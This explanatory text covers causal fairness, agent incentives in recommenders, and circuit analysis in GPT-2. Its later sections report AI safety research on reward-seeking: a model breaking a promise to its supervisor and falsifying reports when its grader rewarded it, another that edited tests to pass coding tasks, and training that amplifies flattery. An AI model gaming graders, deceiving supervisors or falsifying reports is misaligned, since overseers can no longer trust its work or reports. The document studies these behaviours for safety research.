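The first term is the direct effect. The second is the effect of race on schooling multiplied by the total effect of schooling on the grade. Subtracting their sum leaves the permitted influence of race on the test score in place.

**Constraining the model** means removing the effect during training. According to Chiappa and Gillam, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser estimate the forbidden effect as the model learns and allow only parameter values that keep the effect within a small range. Their model then has to average over every variable that race affects along a forbidden path to make a prediction. If the college forbids the education path, those variables include education and the test score. Two applicants of the same race who scored 60 and 90 would get the same prediction, whereas a correction that added 10 points to each score would keep them 30 points apart.

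The correction retains more information because it relies on stronger assumptions. It requires an estimate of what each applicant would have scored under the other race, which a linear model gives only if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows how much depends on such assumptions. Suppose every applicant has two potential scores, one for each race, and the two follow a joint normal distribution. The mean and spread of each can be estimated from data, but the correlation between them can't, because nobody takes the test as a member of both races. A predictor that measures how far applicants are from their own group's mean, in units of that group's spread, has the same distribution of predictions in both groups. But it is counterfactually fair only if the correlation is exactly 1, so that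 everyone would keep their relative position under the other race.

**Bounding the effect** avoids choosing a value for the unknown correlation. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines a general measure with two settings: the set of paths and the facts about a person to condition on. Choosing all paths and the person's full record gives counterfactual fairness. Choosing only the edge from race to the decision, with no individual facts, gives direct discrimination across a whole population. When the data do not determine the measure, the method finds the smallest and largest values compatible with the data.

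It does so by sorting people into types according to how they would respond to each possible input. Suppose a college admits 40% of one group and 60% of another, and race has no common cause with admission. We want to know what share of the first group's rejected applicants the college would have admitted had they been of the other race. There are four types of applicant: those who would get in under either race, under neither, only under the first, or only under the second. If a share r of applicants would get in only under the first race, the share who would get in only under the second must be 20% + r to match the two admission rates. Since r can be anything from 0 to 40%, that second share is between 20% and 60% of applicants. The college rejects 60% of the first group, so between a third and all of those rejected applicants would have got in under the other race.

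This range is wide, but it shows that the college would have admitted at least a third of them. The method requires the causal graph but no particular form for the equations, and it can handle many variables and hidden common causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also covers spurious effects, the part of a gap between groups that comes from factors associated with race rather than race itself.

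Making predictions counterfactually fair can reduce accuracy only modestly. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The typical error was 0.873 with race, sex, entrance-test scores and earlier grades as inputs, and 0.894 without race and sex. They also tested two counterfactually fair models. The first assumed that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, influenced all the grades, and its error was 0.929. The second used only the part of each student's earlier results that race and sex did not explain, and its error was 0.918. The second model was more accurate than the first because it made a stronger assumption, and its fairness depends on that assumption being true.

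### Fewer graduates and less diversity

Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what would happen if a college adopted such a constraint and then chose the best policy that satisfied it. They consider decision-makers who all want students to graduate and who put different weights, possibly zero, on diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is:

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · [x belongs to the under-represented group]

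where λ is the weight on diversity and the bracket is 1 or 0. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy, within the same limit on places, is better in the eyes of every one of these decision-makers. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each causal definition they tested was dominated in this way. Another policy would have produced more graduates and also admitted more students from the under-represented group.

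They then prove that, for four of the five definitions, this holds for almost every distribution of applicants. The exceptional distributions are negligible, in the sense that a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly one half. The fifth definition, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted, and for it they prove dominance only in some common cases. For path-specific fairness, the theorem has three main conditions:

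- The decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all.
- Applicants' values are spread out smoothly, with no large block of people tied at the same value. This must also hold for the values they would have under the other race.
- The part of the record in W takes finitely many values, at least two of which occur in every group.

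Any efficient policy in this setting sets a cut-off for each group and admits everyone above it. With two groups, the number of places and the fairness condition at one value of W are enough to fix both cut-offs, so the condition holds at a second value of W only by coincidence.

Their other theorem implies that, in the admissions example, if W is the applicant's race and test score, path-specific fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. The proof starts with the kind of applicant who has the best chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of all the people this applicant might have been under the other race. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it is at the maximum. If every score was possible for this applicant under the other race, then everyone of that race must have the best chance.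 The same argument in reverse extends the result to the applicant's own race. If the record also included age, which race does not affect, the college could choose among applicants by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result depends heavily on the condition about "any score at all". If the 15-point shift of the rejected applicant held for everyone, the result would fail, and a college could satisfy counterfactual fairness with cut-offs of 60 for one group and 75 for the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect the effect of race on scores to vary from person to person, which seems right for schooling. But the simple additive models that make corrections easy to calculate keep the fair policy from being a lottery because they assume the same shift for everyone.

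Silva, who helped write the original definition, argues that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, so a college can still pursue other aims in its decisions. It could predict graduation fairly and then reserve places for students from certain backgrounds. This answers the complaint about diversity, because the final decision no longer has to satisfy the constraint, but it doesn't answer the lottery argument. A prediction computed only from race and test score has to satisfy the same averaging condition, so under the same assumptions it would be the same for everybody, and the college could not use it to rank applicants.

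Silva also addresses the loss of graduates. Students held back by prejudice at school may face more of it at college, so a college that uses a fair prediction may admit people who are then more likely to fail. Silva proposes that institutions share the burden of failure, for example by making it easy for students to transfer to a programme that suits them better. Whether a college would pay for this is a separate question. The theorem concerns the number of degrees earned under existing conditions, so it doesn't cover the effect of such changes.

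Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, accept the criticism and change what the college tries to maximise. They call an applicant's features essential if it would be legitimate to base decisions on them even when they are correlated with race. They call a goal fair if, once the essential features are known, also knowing the applicant's race would not help achieve it. In their simulation, a university admits half of 100,000 applicants. With the test score as the essential feature, they adjusted the university's goal until knowing race in addition to the score no longer helped achieve it. The number of graduates fell from 25,670 to 25,573, while the number of graduates from the minority group rose from 5,067 to 5,461.

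This approach uses a principle to set the weight on diversity and still yields an efficient policy, but it requires a moral choice about which feature is essential. If that feature is graduation itself, the original goal was already fair and the approach changes nothing.

Jørgensen and colleagues also identify a kind of discrimination that can't be detected by tracing causal paths. An employer might use an application to guess who will take parental leave. Future leave does not cause anything in the application, so no path runs from leave to the hiring decision, and every policy based on the application passes the causal tests.

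Another response is to measure the trade-offs and let people weigh them. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate how much forbidding each path increases prediction error and how much it narrows the gap between groups. A college could then see which prohibition narrows the gap most for a given loss of accuracy. On real datasets, they find that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

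The dominance theorem applies only to people who judge policies by their results. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes fairness in how a committee decides from fairness in who gets in. The theorem does not cover someone who thinks it wrong to reject an applicant because of race, whatever the overall results. For that person, it shows what is lost by following the principle, and part of that loss awkwardly falls on the group the principle was meant to protect.

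### Can race change while the person stays the same?

All of this assumes that the rejected applicant has a counterpart of another race whose education is worth 70. The statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation" is a reason to doubt such comparisons, because nobody can change an applicant's race and watch what happens.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that unequal schools, segregated neighbourhoods and other people's expectations are part of what it is to belong to a race in a particular society, rather than consequences of a trait the person already has. An arrow from race to education would then separate race from one of its own components. Changing an applicant's race while keeping everything that makes up their social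 position would not really change their race, and if we change their social position too, it is unclear in what sense we are still talking about the same applicant. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart make a related argument in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). They doubt that social categories such as race allow the hypothetical changes that counterfactual fairness requires. If they don't, it is unclear what would make a claim about the applicant's counterpart true.

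One answer is to study the perception of race. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can change the name on a job application or mask a person's appearance. This gives the edge from race to a decision a clear meaning, because the experiment changes exactly what the decision-maker sees. It doesn't help with the path through education, because changing the name on an application doesn't change the applicant's schooling.

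Kusner and colleagues offer an answer that does cover schooling. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, such as moving a child to another school district or altering what teachers expect of that child. Each change might be feasible even if nobody could make them all together. Silva adds that race can be complex and still have aspects that are causes. This is a good reply to the claim that race has no effects, but it does less to justify the number 70, since a different set of changes would give a different number.

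The race of the applicant's mother may have affected where the family lived. If we change only the applicant's race, the family stays in the same neighbourhood, and education might rise to 63. If we also change the mother's race, it might rise to 70. Kusner and colleagues recommended that the protected attributes normally include those of ancestors such as the mother. Silva has since stressed that the definition never required this and that the choice is a value judgement. The modeller therefore makes a moral choice when deciding what the race variable includes, before anyone lists the forbidden paths.

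The objection therefore applies most strongly to precise claims about long causal paths through a person's life. It does little to weaken a claim that a program gives the same application a lower score under a different name, which researchers test when they study language models that screen résumés.

### Forbidden paths and US law

US discrimination law has two main categories. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment corresponds only loosely to the direct edge from race to the decision, and disparate impact only loosely to the indirect paths.

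The direct effect matches disparate treatment fairly well. For example, the employment ruling that Pearl quotes concerns only the direct edge. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that counterfactual fairness can be understood as codifying disparate treatment, but it forbids much more, since it would also hold a college responsible for the schools its applicants attended.

Disparate impact fits less well, because a claim begins with a gap between groups and needs no counterfactual about any individual. A common rule of thumb is that one group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of another's. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, connect this rule to the thresholds in some fairness measures. Berkeley's admission rate for women was 78% of its rate for men, so it would narrowly fail the rule.

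Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. The challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt. So whether the path from race through a test to a hiring decision is lawful may depend on how well the test predicts job performance. A fixed list of forbidden paths doesn't account for this. Plečko and Bareinboim's measure of the accuracy lost on each path comes closer to what a court would want to know, and they report that the European Court of Justice has accepted a loss of accuracy as part of a justification in some rulings.

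College admissions come under a different part of the Act, Title VI, which applies to institutions that receive federal money and gives weaker support to disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025, an executive order told those agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. Title VII's disparate-impact provision is in the statute itself, so only Congress or the courts can undo it.

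The law on remedies conflicts more sharply with the fairness literature. In 2022, Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrated a natural use of path-specific fairness with a college that permits the direct edge from race to the decision, to allow affirmative action, but forbids the indirect path through a biased test. A year later, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so the direct edge is now the one that the law most clearly forbids.

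Correcting the education path has the same problem, because the program has to know an applicant's race before it can add the 10 points. The ruling still lets a college consider an applicant's own account of how race has affected their life, if the account is tied to a quality or ability the applicant would bring to the college. So the rejected applicant could write about the schooling behind the score of 60, and the college could consider that, but it could not lawfully add 10 points to the score of every applicant of the same race.

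## A content recommender: removing the incentive to change users' preferences

Fairness researchers mostly study what influences a decision, such as the effect of race on admission, while researchers on agent incentives mostly study the effects a decision has. A system that learns to maximise a score may raise it in ways its designers did not intend, including by changing things they would rather it left alone.

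A program that recommends articles to a website's users might earn a reward for every click. It can get more clicks by learning what users like, or by changing their tastes until those tastes are easier to predict. The designers want the program only to learn users' tastes, but it earns the same reward for a click either way.

### Finding an agent's incentives in a graph

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such systems with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Edges into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides. All nodes start with a structural equation except decisions, which get theirs when the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing an action given its observations. Adding a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model,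 so the counterfactuals defined earlier apply to it.

In the recommender's diagram, the choice of article affects clicks directly and also affects the user's preferences, which affect later clicks. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of cooking articles and 50% of political ones, and the recommender shows one article a day for two days. Showing a political article on the first day raises the click rate for political articles to 90% on the second, while showing a cooking article changes nothing. On the second day, the recommender shows whichever kind of article the user then likes best.

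| First article | Preferences on day two | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | As after cooking | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Political | As after politics | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| Political | As after cooking | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

The optimal recommender starts with politics, although the user prefers cooking. The third row is a nested counterfactual that keeps the political article but gives the user the preferences they would have had after the cooking article. This reduces clicks by 0.3. That reduction is the total indirect effect through preferences, and because it isn't zero, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's preferences.

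In general, let a* be an optimal decision and d an alternative. There is an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if, for some d and given what the agent observes:

E[U(a*, X(d))] ≠ E[U(a*)]

If several decisions are optimal, the inequality must hold for all of them. The incentive is instrumental because X need not appear in the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive, meaning that some choice of equations produces it, exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because other equations on the same graph don't produce it. For example, a recommender whose articles never changed anyone's tastes could be drawn with the same graph but would have no such incentive.

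The diagrams also apply to influences on a decision. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects grades, while gender affects neither. An optimal predictor has an incentive to use the school, so its predictions respond to race. If the predictor were not given the school, its predictions would no longer respond to race.

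### State that is hard to reward and easy to manipulate

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the recommender's incentive to change users' preferences. Designing a better reward, with penalties for bad changes, would require someone to specify which preferences users ought to have. Their method is for what they call delicate state, meaning any part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

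They give five reasons why a reward may be hard to specify:

- There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, as with political opinions.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not trust themselves to describe it.
- The agent may be able to disable the reward, for instance if the delicate state is the program that computes it.
- The law may forbid deliberate influence, as it does with some market prices.
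- The designers may want a division of roles, like a legal system that asks judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues want an agent that takes account of what users like but gains nothing by altering it. Leaving preferences out of the reward doesn't achieve this, because clicks depend on them anyway. Nor should the agent aim to hold preferences constant, since it would then have a reason to counteract changes that users made on their own. Choosing which parts of the world to protect in this way is a moral decision, like choosing which paths to forbid in admissions.

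### The path-specific objective

To build such an agent, the designers first divide the state of the world into a delicate part Z and a robust part S. Here, Z is users' preferences, and S includes their loyalty to the site, which the recommender may legitimately earn through good service. At each step, the agent's action and both parts of the current state can affect both parts of the next state.

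The designers then mark the edges along which an action's effects will count. Starting with the decision under evaluation, they leave out every edge into Z from an action or the robust state. Leaving out only the edges from actions would leave an indirect path to Z, since a good recommendation makes users more loyal, loyal users read more articles, and reading more articles changes their preferences.

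With these edges unmarked, no permitted path leads from the action to Z. Every variable in Z therefore keeps the value it would have had under a default action ā. The path-specific effect of an action a on utility is:

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā)

This is the pure direct effect, with the whole future course of the delicate state as the mediator. The second term is the same for every a, so the agent only has to maximise the first, which scores each action as if the delicate state had evolved under the default. Later actions also affect the total, so the agent evaluates one decision at a time, assuming that it will choose later actions using the policy it currently expects to follow.

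With the cooking article as the default, the recommender in the example scores cooking 1.2 and politics 1.1, so it starts with cooking. The political article's advantage came entirely from the change in the user's preferences. Without that change, starting with politics yields 0.1 fewer clicks than starting with cooking.

Experiments on users could not determine this score over several steps, because loyalty is a recanting witness: it has to take its new value as an input to later clicks and its default value as an input to preferences. Farquhar and colleagues note that the score can still be computed in a simulation, where the designers can rerun the same users under a different action. For a real website, the result is accurate only to the extent that the simulated users behave like the real ones.

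### Three choices of default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have evolved.

A **policy baseline** simulates what would happen to the delicate state (here, users' preferences) under some other policy that the designers trust. The paper describes this as the most principled choice, but it requires simulating the full system. A **state baseline** uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, given its previous value. A **fixed state** holds it at its current value, which requires only a measurement and works best when little change is likely.

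The estimate must not depend on anything that the action being evaluated affects, or the incentive would return. All three methods meet this condition, so even a crude estimate removes the incentive, though it makes the recommendations worse. If a user's interest in football grows before a World Cup, an agent that uses a fixed state will undervalue football articles for the weeks ahead. If the supposedly trustworthy policy used as a baseline would itself make users more extreme, the agent will plan for extreme users, though it has no incentive to make them extreme.

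### A person on the path

A small example by Farquhar and colleagues shows how the resulting agent behaves. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If it takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives, and it gets a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the short path.

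A standard agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate. With a fixed state as the default, it scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and then taking the short path scores 0, so the agent takes the long path for 1.

Suppose the person falls into the river by accident. The current state has changed, so at the next decision the default is that the person is in the river, and the agent takes the short path, which scores 10. To test this, the researchers gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person in without planning to. They also calculated what each agent would have earned if pushing carried a penalty of 11, which represents what the designers really care about.

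| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | Takes the short path only after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty. In this case a penalty for pushing people into rivers would be easy to write, so the objective would be unnecessary. Its low reward is deliberate because the reward omits something that matters.

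The agent also has no incentive to improve the person's position, because the objective cuts the routes to both good and bad changes in the delicate state. It would not pull them out of the river for the sake of anything that followed from their being on dry land. This may be exactly what the designers want for political opinions, but they would need a different objective if they wanted the agent to help someone who can't swim.

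### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the objective on a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, it draws a sample of users, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The network receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users who click become more loyal, and users become more interested in the type of article they have just seen.

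The networks learn to predict clicks by gradient descent, and every 10 steps the best-scoring networks in a population replace the worst. A network that has made its own users more predictable tends to score well, so it is more likely to replace others. The path-specific versions compute these scores with users' preferences set to default values. The fixed-state version uses the initial preferences, the policy baseline simulates the effect of recommending articles at random, and the state baseline assumes that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

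Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with similar accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Users' loyalty changed about as much as with ordinary training, as intended, because the researchers had not classed it as delicate. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

The comparison also included the method Krueger and colleagues proposed, which moves the networks to different groups of users so that a network doesn't benefit from the changes it causes. Preferences drifted less at first under this method, but only because the constant moves slowed learning. The moves later made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted more.

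Users' preferences still drifted under every method, and drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. In this simulation, people come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics, so it strengthens those preferences whether or not its objective rewards this. The path-specific objective removes the drift caused by the incentive, but not the drift caused by good recommendations.

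For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, that delicate state must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. For example, a website that makes people type a confirmation before deleting their files makes accidental deletion unlikely, although a saboteur could still delete them easily. The method suits systems whose delicate state is stable in this sense.

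Stability is hard to prove, though one bad outcome is enough to refute it. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for a well-isolated reward program, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. But they note that the assumption could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. A recommender would then systematically radicalise users just by finding what interests them, even if radicalised users brought it no more reward than other users.

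The simulation doesn't measure how serious this problem is on a real website, because the researchers set in advance how strongly each article would change a user's tastes.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier safety proposals are path-specific objectives with particular choices of delicate state and default.

Uesato and colleagues proposed **decoupled approval** in 2020 to stop an agent from tampering with the feedback it learns from. The agent takes one action but receives feedback on a different one, drawn separately from the same policy. If the action taken corrupts the feedback, the corrupted feedback isn't credited to that action. The delicate state is the mechanism that produces the reward, and the default is a second sample from the agent's policy.

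**Counterfactual reward** is for agents whose actions could change the reward function used to judge them. The designers judge the agent by the reward function that would have resulted from a different policy, so this is a policy baseline.

A **frozen preference model** is a model of a user's tastes that the designers stop updating before they use it to reward the recommender. Changing the user's tastes then does not increase the reward, which depends on the old tastes.

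Krueger and colleagues' related method weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the method returns to the same groups of users after a certain number of steps.

The correspondence shows that all these proposals rely on stability, an assumption that earlier work had not acknowledged. An agent is unlikely to rewrite its reward program by accident, so decoupled approval may be safe in this respect. Stability is less plausible for a recommender with a frozen preference model, because it still shows articles to real people, whose tastes can change.

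### What an optimal agent would pursue and what a network learns

An influence diagram shows what an optimal agent would have reason to do. The guarantee for path-specific objectives also concerns optimal policies. A policy that is optimal under the objective is also optimal in a modified world where actions can't affect the delicate state, and so where there is no incentive to affect it. A trained network may not be optimal, and even one that scores perfectly in training may do so for reasons the diagram doesn't represent.

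One complication is that training can strengthen habits that the reward never targets. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If s depends only on the prompt and the response, the average level of the trait changes by:

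ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's responses flatter the user, and one training step makes those responses 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.1, so the share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 60%. The increase is the same whether the flattery earned the reward or merely accompanied something that did. Biologists call this formula the Price equation and use it to study traits under natural selection.

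Soubki and colleagues first checked the formula on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait was correlated with the quality of a response but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

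For the recommender, the trait could be a tendency to pick articles that change people's preferences. A path-specific objective doesn't reward the change itself. But if these articles also get more clicks from users whose preferences are at their default values, training will still favour them. The radicalisation example involves this same covariance between the trait and those clicks, which designers could try to measure during training.

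A behaviour's starting frequency also matters, since training can't amplify one that no response displays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning from their initial frequency and their advantage under the reward. With one constant fitted on a single run, predicted reward gains correlated at 0.79 with actual gains across 318 runs. Two networks with the same objective, and so the same influence diagram, can therefore develop different behaviours if the starting frequencies differ.

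### Testing whether a model pursues its grader's approval

Different aims can also produce the same behaviour throughout training. A model may do what its users want, or it may do whatever it predicts its grader, the automated process that scores its output, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, we can't tell from the model's output which it is doing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on these beliefs. To measure it, they train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's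 documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is how often a copy writes in the first style, the measure is:

R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive difference means that the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it and adopt the style for their sake. Early versions of the experiment had this problem.

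The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European regulations, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the earliest and latest stages against all three, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

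They also tested the model on a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that values honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that values finishing the task.

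| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more honest than the early one when it believed honesty was rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

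The measurement is valid only if the documents affect behaviour solely through beliefs about who prefers what, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not broadly check for other changes in the models. At the early stage, for example, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. Biases in the documents can't easily explain why the difference grew, since both stages used the same documents. The researchers also examined whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found none adequate.

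As a further check, they tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The cheating model preferred the grader's favoured style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the increase suggests that the model had learned something broader than a few tricks.

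All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such growth. Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get their documents right, had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents needed more work. Still, the simplest reading is that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

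*Physics of RL*, a blog post, offers one hypothesis about when models learn to seek reward. A model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation. But working out what the grader rewards is useful in many kinds of task, unlike a memorised action, which is useful in only one. In the post's mathematical model, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

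In the work covered here, nobody has run these tests on a recommender with a path-specific objective, but the same difficulty would arise. One network might learn to recommend what users already like, while another might learn to pursue whatever the scoring process counts. Both would have the same influence diagram and would leave users' preferences alone during training. But the second would have an incentive to change those preferences once it predicted that the score would count the resulting gains.

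Distinguishing them requires intervening on the network. Retraining on invented documents is imprecise because it can alter much more than a single belief. Højmark and colleagues also describe a more targeted experiment, in which Anthropic researchers found an internal representation of the grader in their model Claude Fable 5 and steered the model's activations against it. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of its success in training had depended on that representation.

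## The circuit that completes names in GPT-2

To steer a model's activations, researchers first have to find the ones that matter. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a much-studied attempt to do this, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

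A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities. Wang and colleagues defined the outcome Y as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Y averaged 3.56 across 100,000 generated sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

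GPT-2 small was already far smaller than the best models in 2022. Researchers still test new methods on this task because Wang and colleagues worked out by hand what many of the relevant components do, so researchers can check a new method's results against those findings.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

For each word in the sentence, GPT-2 keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the word and its position. Each of twelve layers in turn then reads from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final word into logits.

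Each layer has 12 attention heads, for 144 in total. A head moves information from earlier words to later ones. It compares a "query" computed at the current word with "keys" computed at earlier words, and the better a key matches, the more strongly the head "attends to" that word. The head then copies a mixture of "values" from the words it attends to into the current word's stream. L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

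Each head only adds to the residual stream, so it can affect the output directly or through any later head, and information can bypass any given head.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 completes names mostly by using a circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the remaining one.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
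|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to locate the first "John" from the second |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass this on to the end of the sentence, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
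| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly do little until someone disables the name movers |

The S in S-inhibition stands for "subject", meaning the repeated name. The four S-inhibition heads transmit both the identity of that name and the position where it first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the identity signal lowered Y from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

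The circuit leaves out the layers' other components, called MLPs, which process each word's stream separately. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs in detail, but found that the model could not do the task with every MLP after the first layer disabled.

### Path patching step by step

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which *APP* (2025) describes as one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits. It requires two prompts. The treatment is a sentence like the one about Mary and John. The baseline uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so no name is repeated and no single answer is right.

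The researcher picks one head as the sender and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The measurement then takes four runs:

1. Run the baseline prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the treatment prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the treatment prompt again, giving the sender its baseline output and freezing every other head at its treatment output. The MLPs recompute. Save the values that the receivers would now take.
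4. Run the treatment prompt a last time with the receivers set to those saved values, and let everything after them recompute.

The change in Y is the effect of the connection from sender to receiver. Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route through them.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver. Three heads lowered Y sharply when patched, and two others raised it. They called the first group name movers and the second negative name movers. Next, they used the name movers' queries as the receivers and found the S-inhibition heads. They then found the duplicate-token and induction heads through the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the previous-token heads through the keys of the induction heads.

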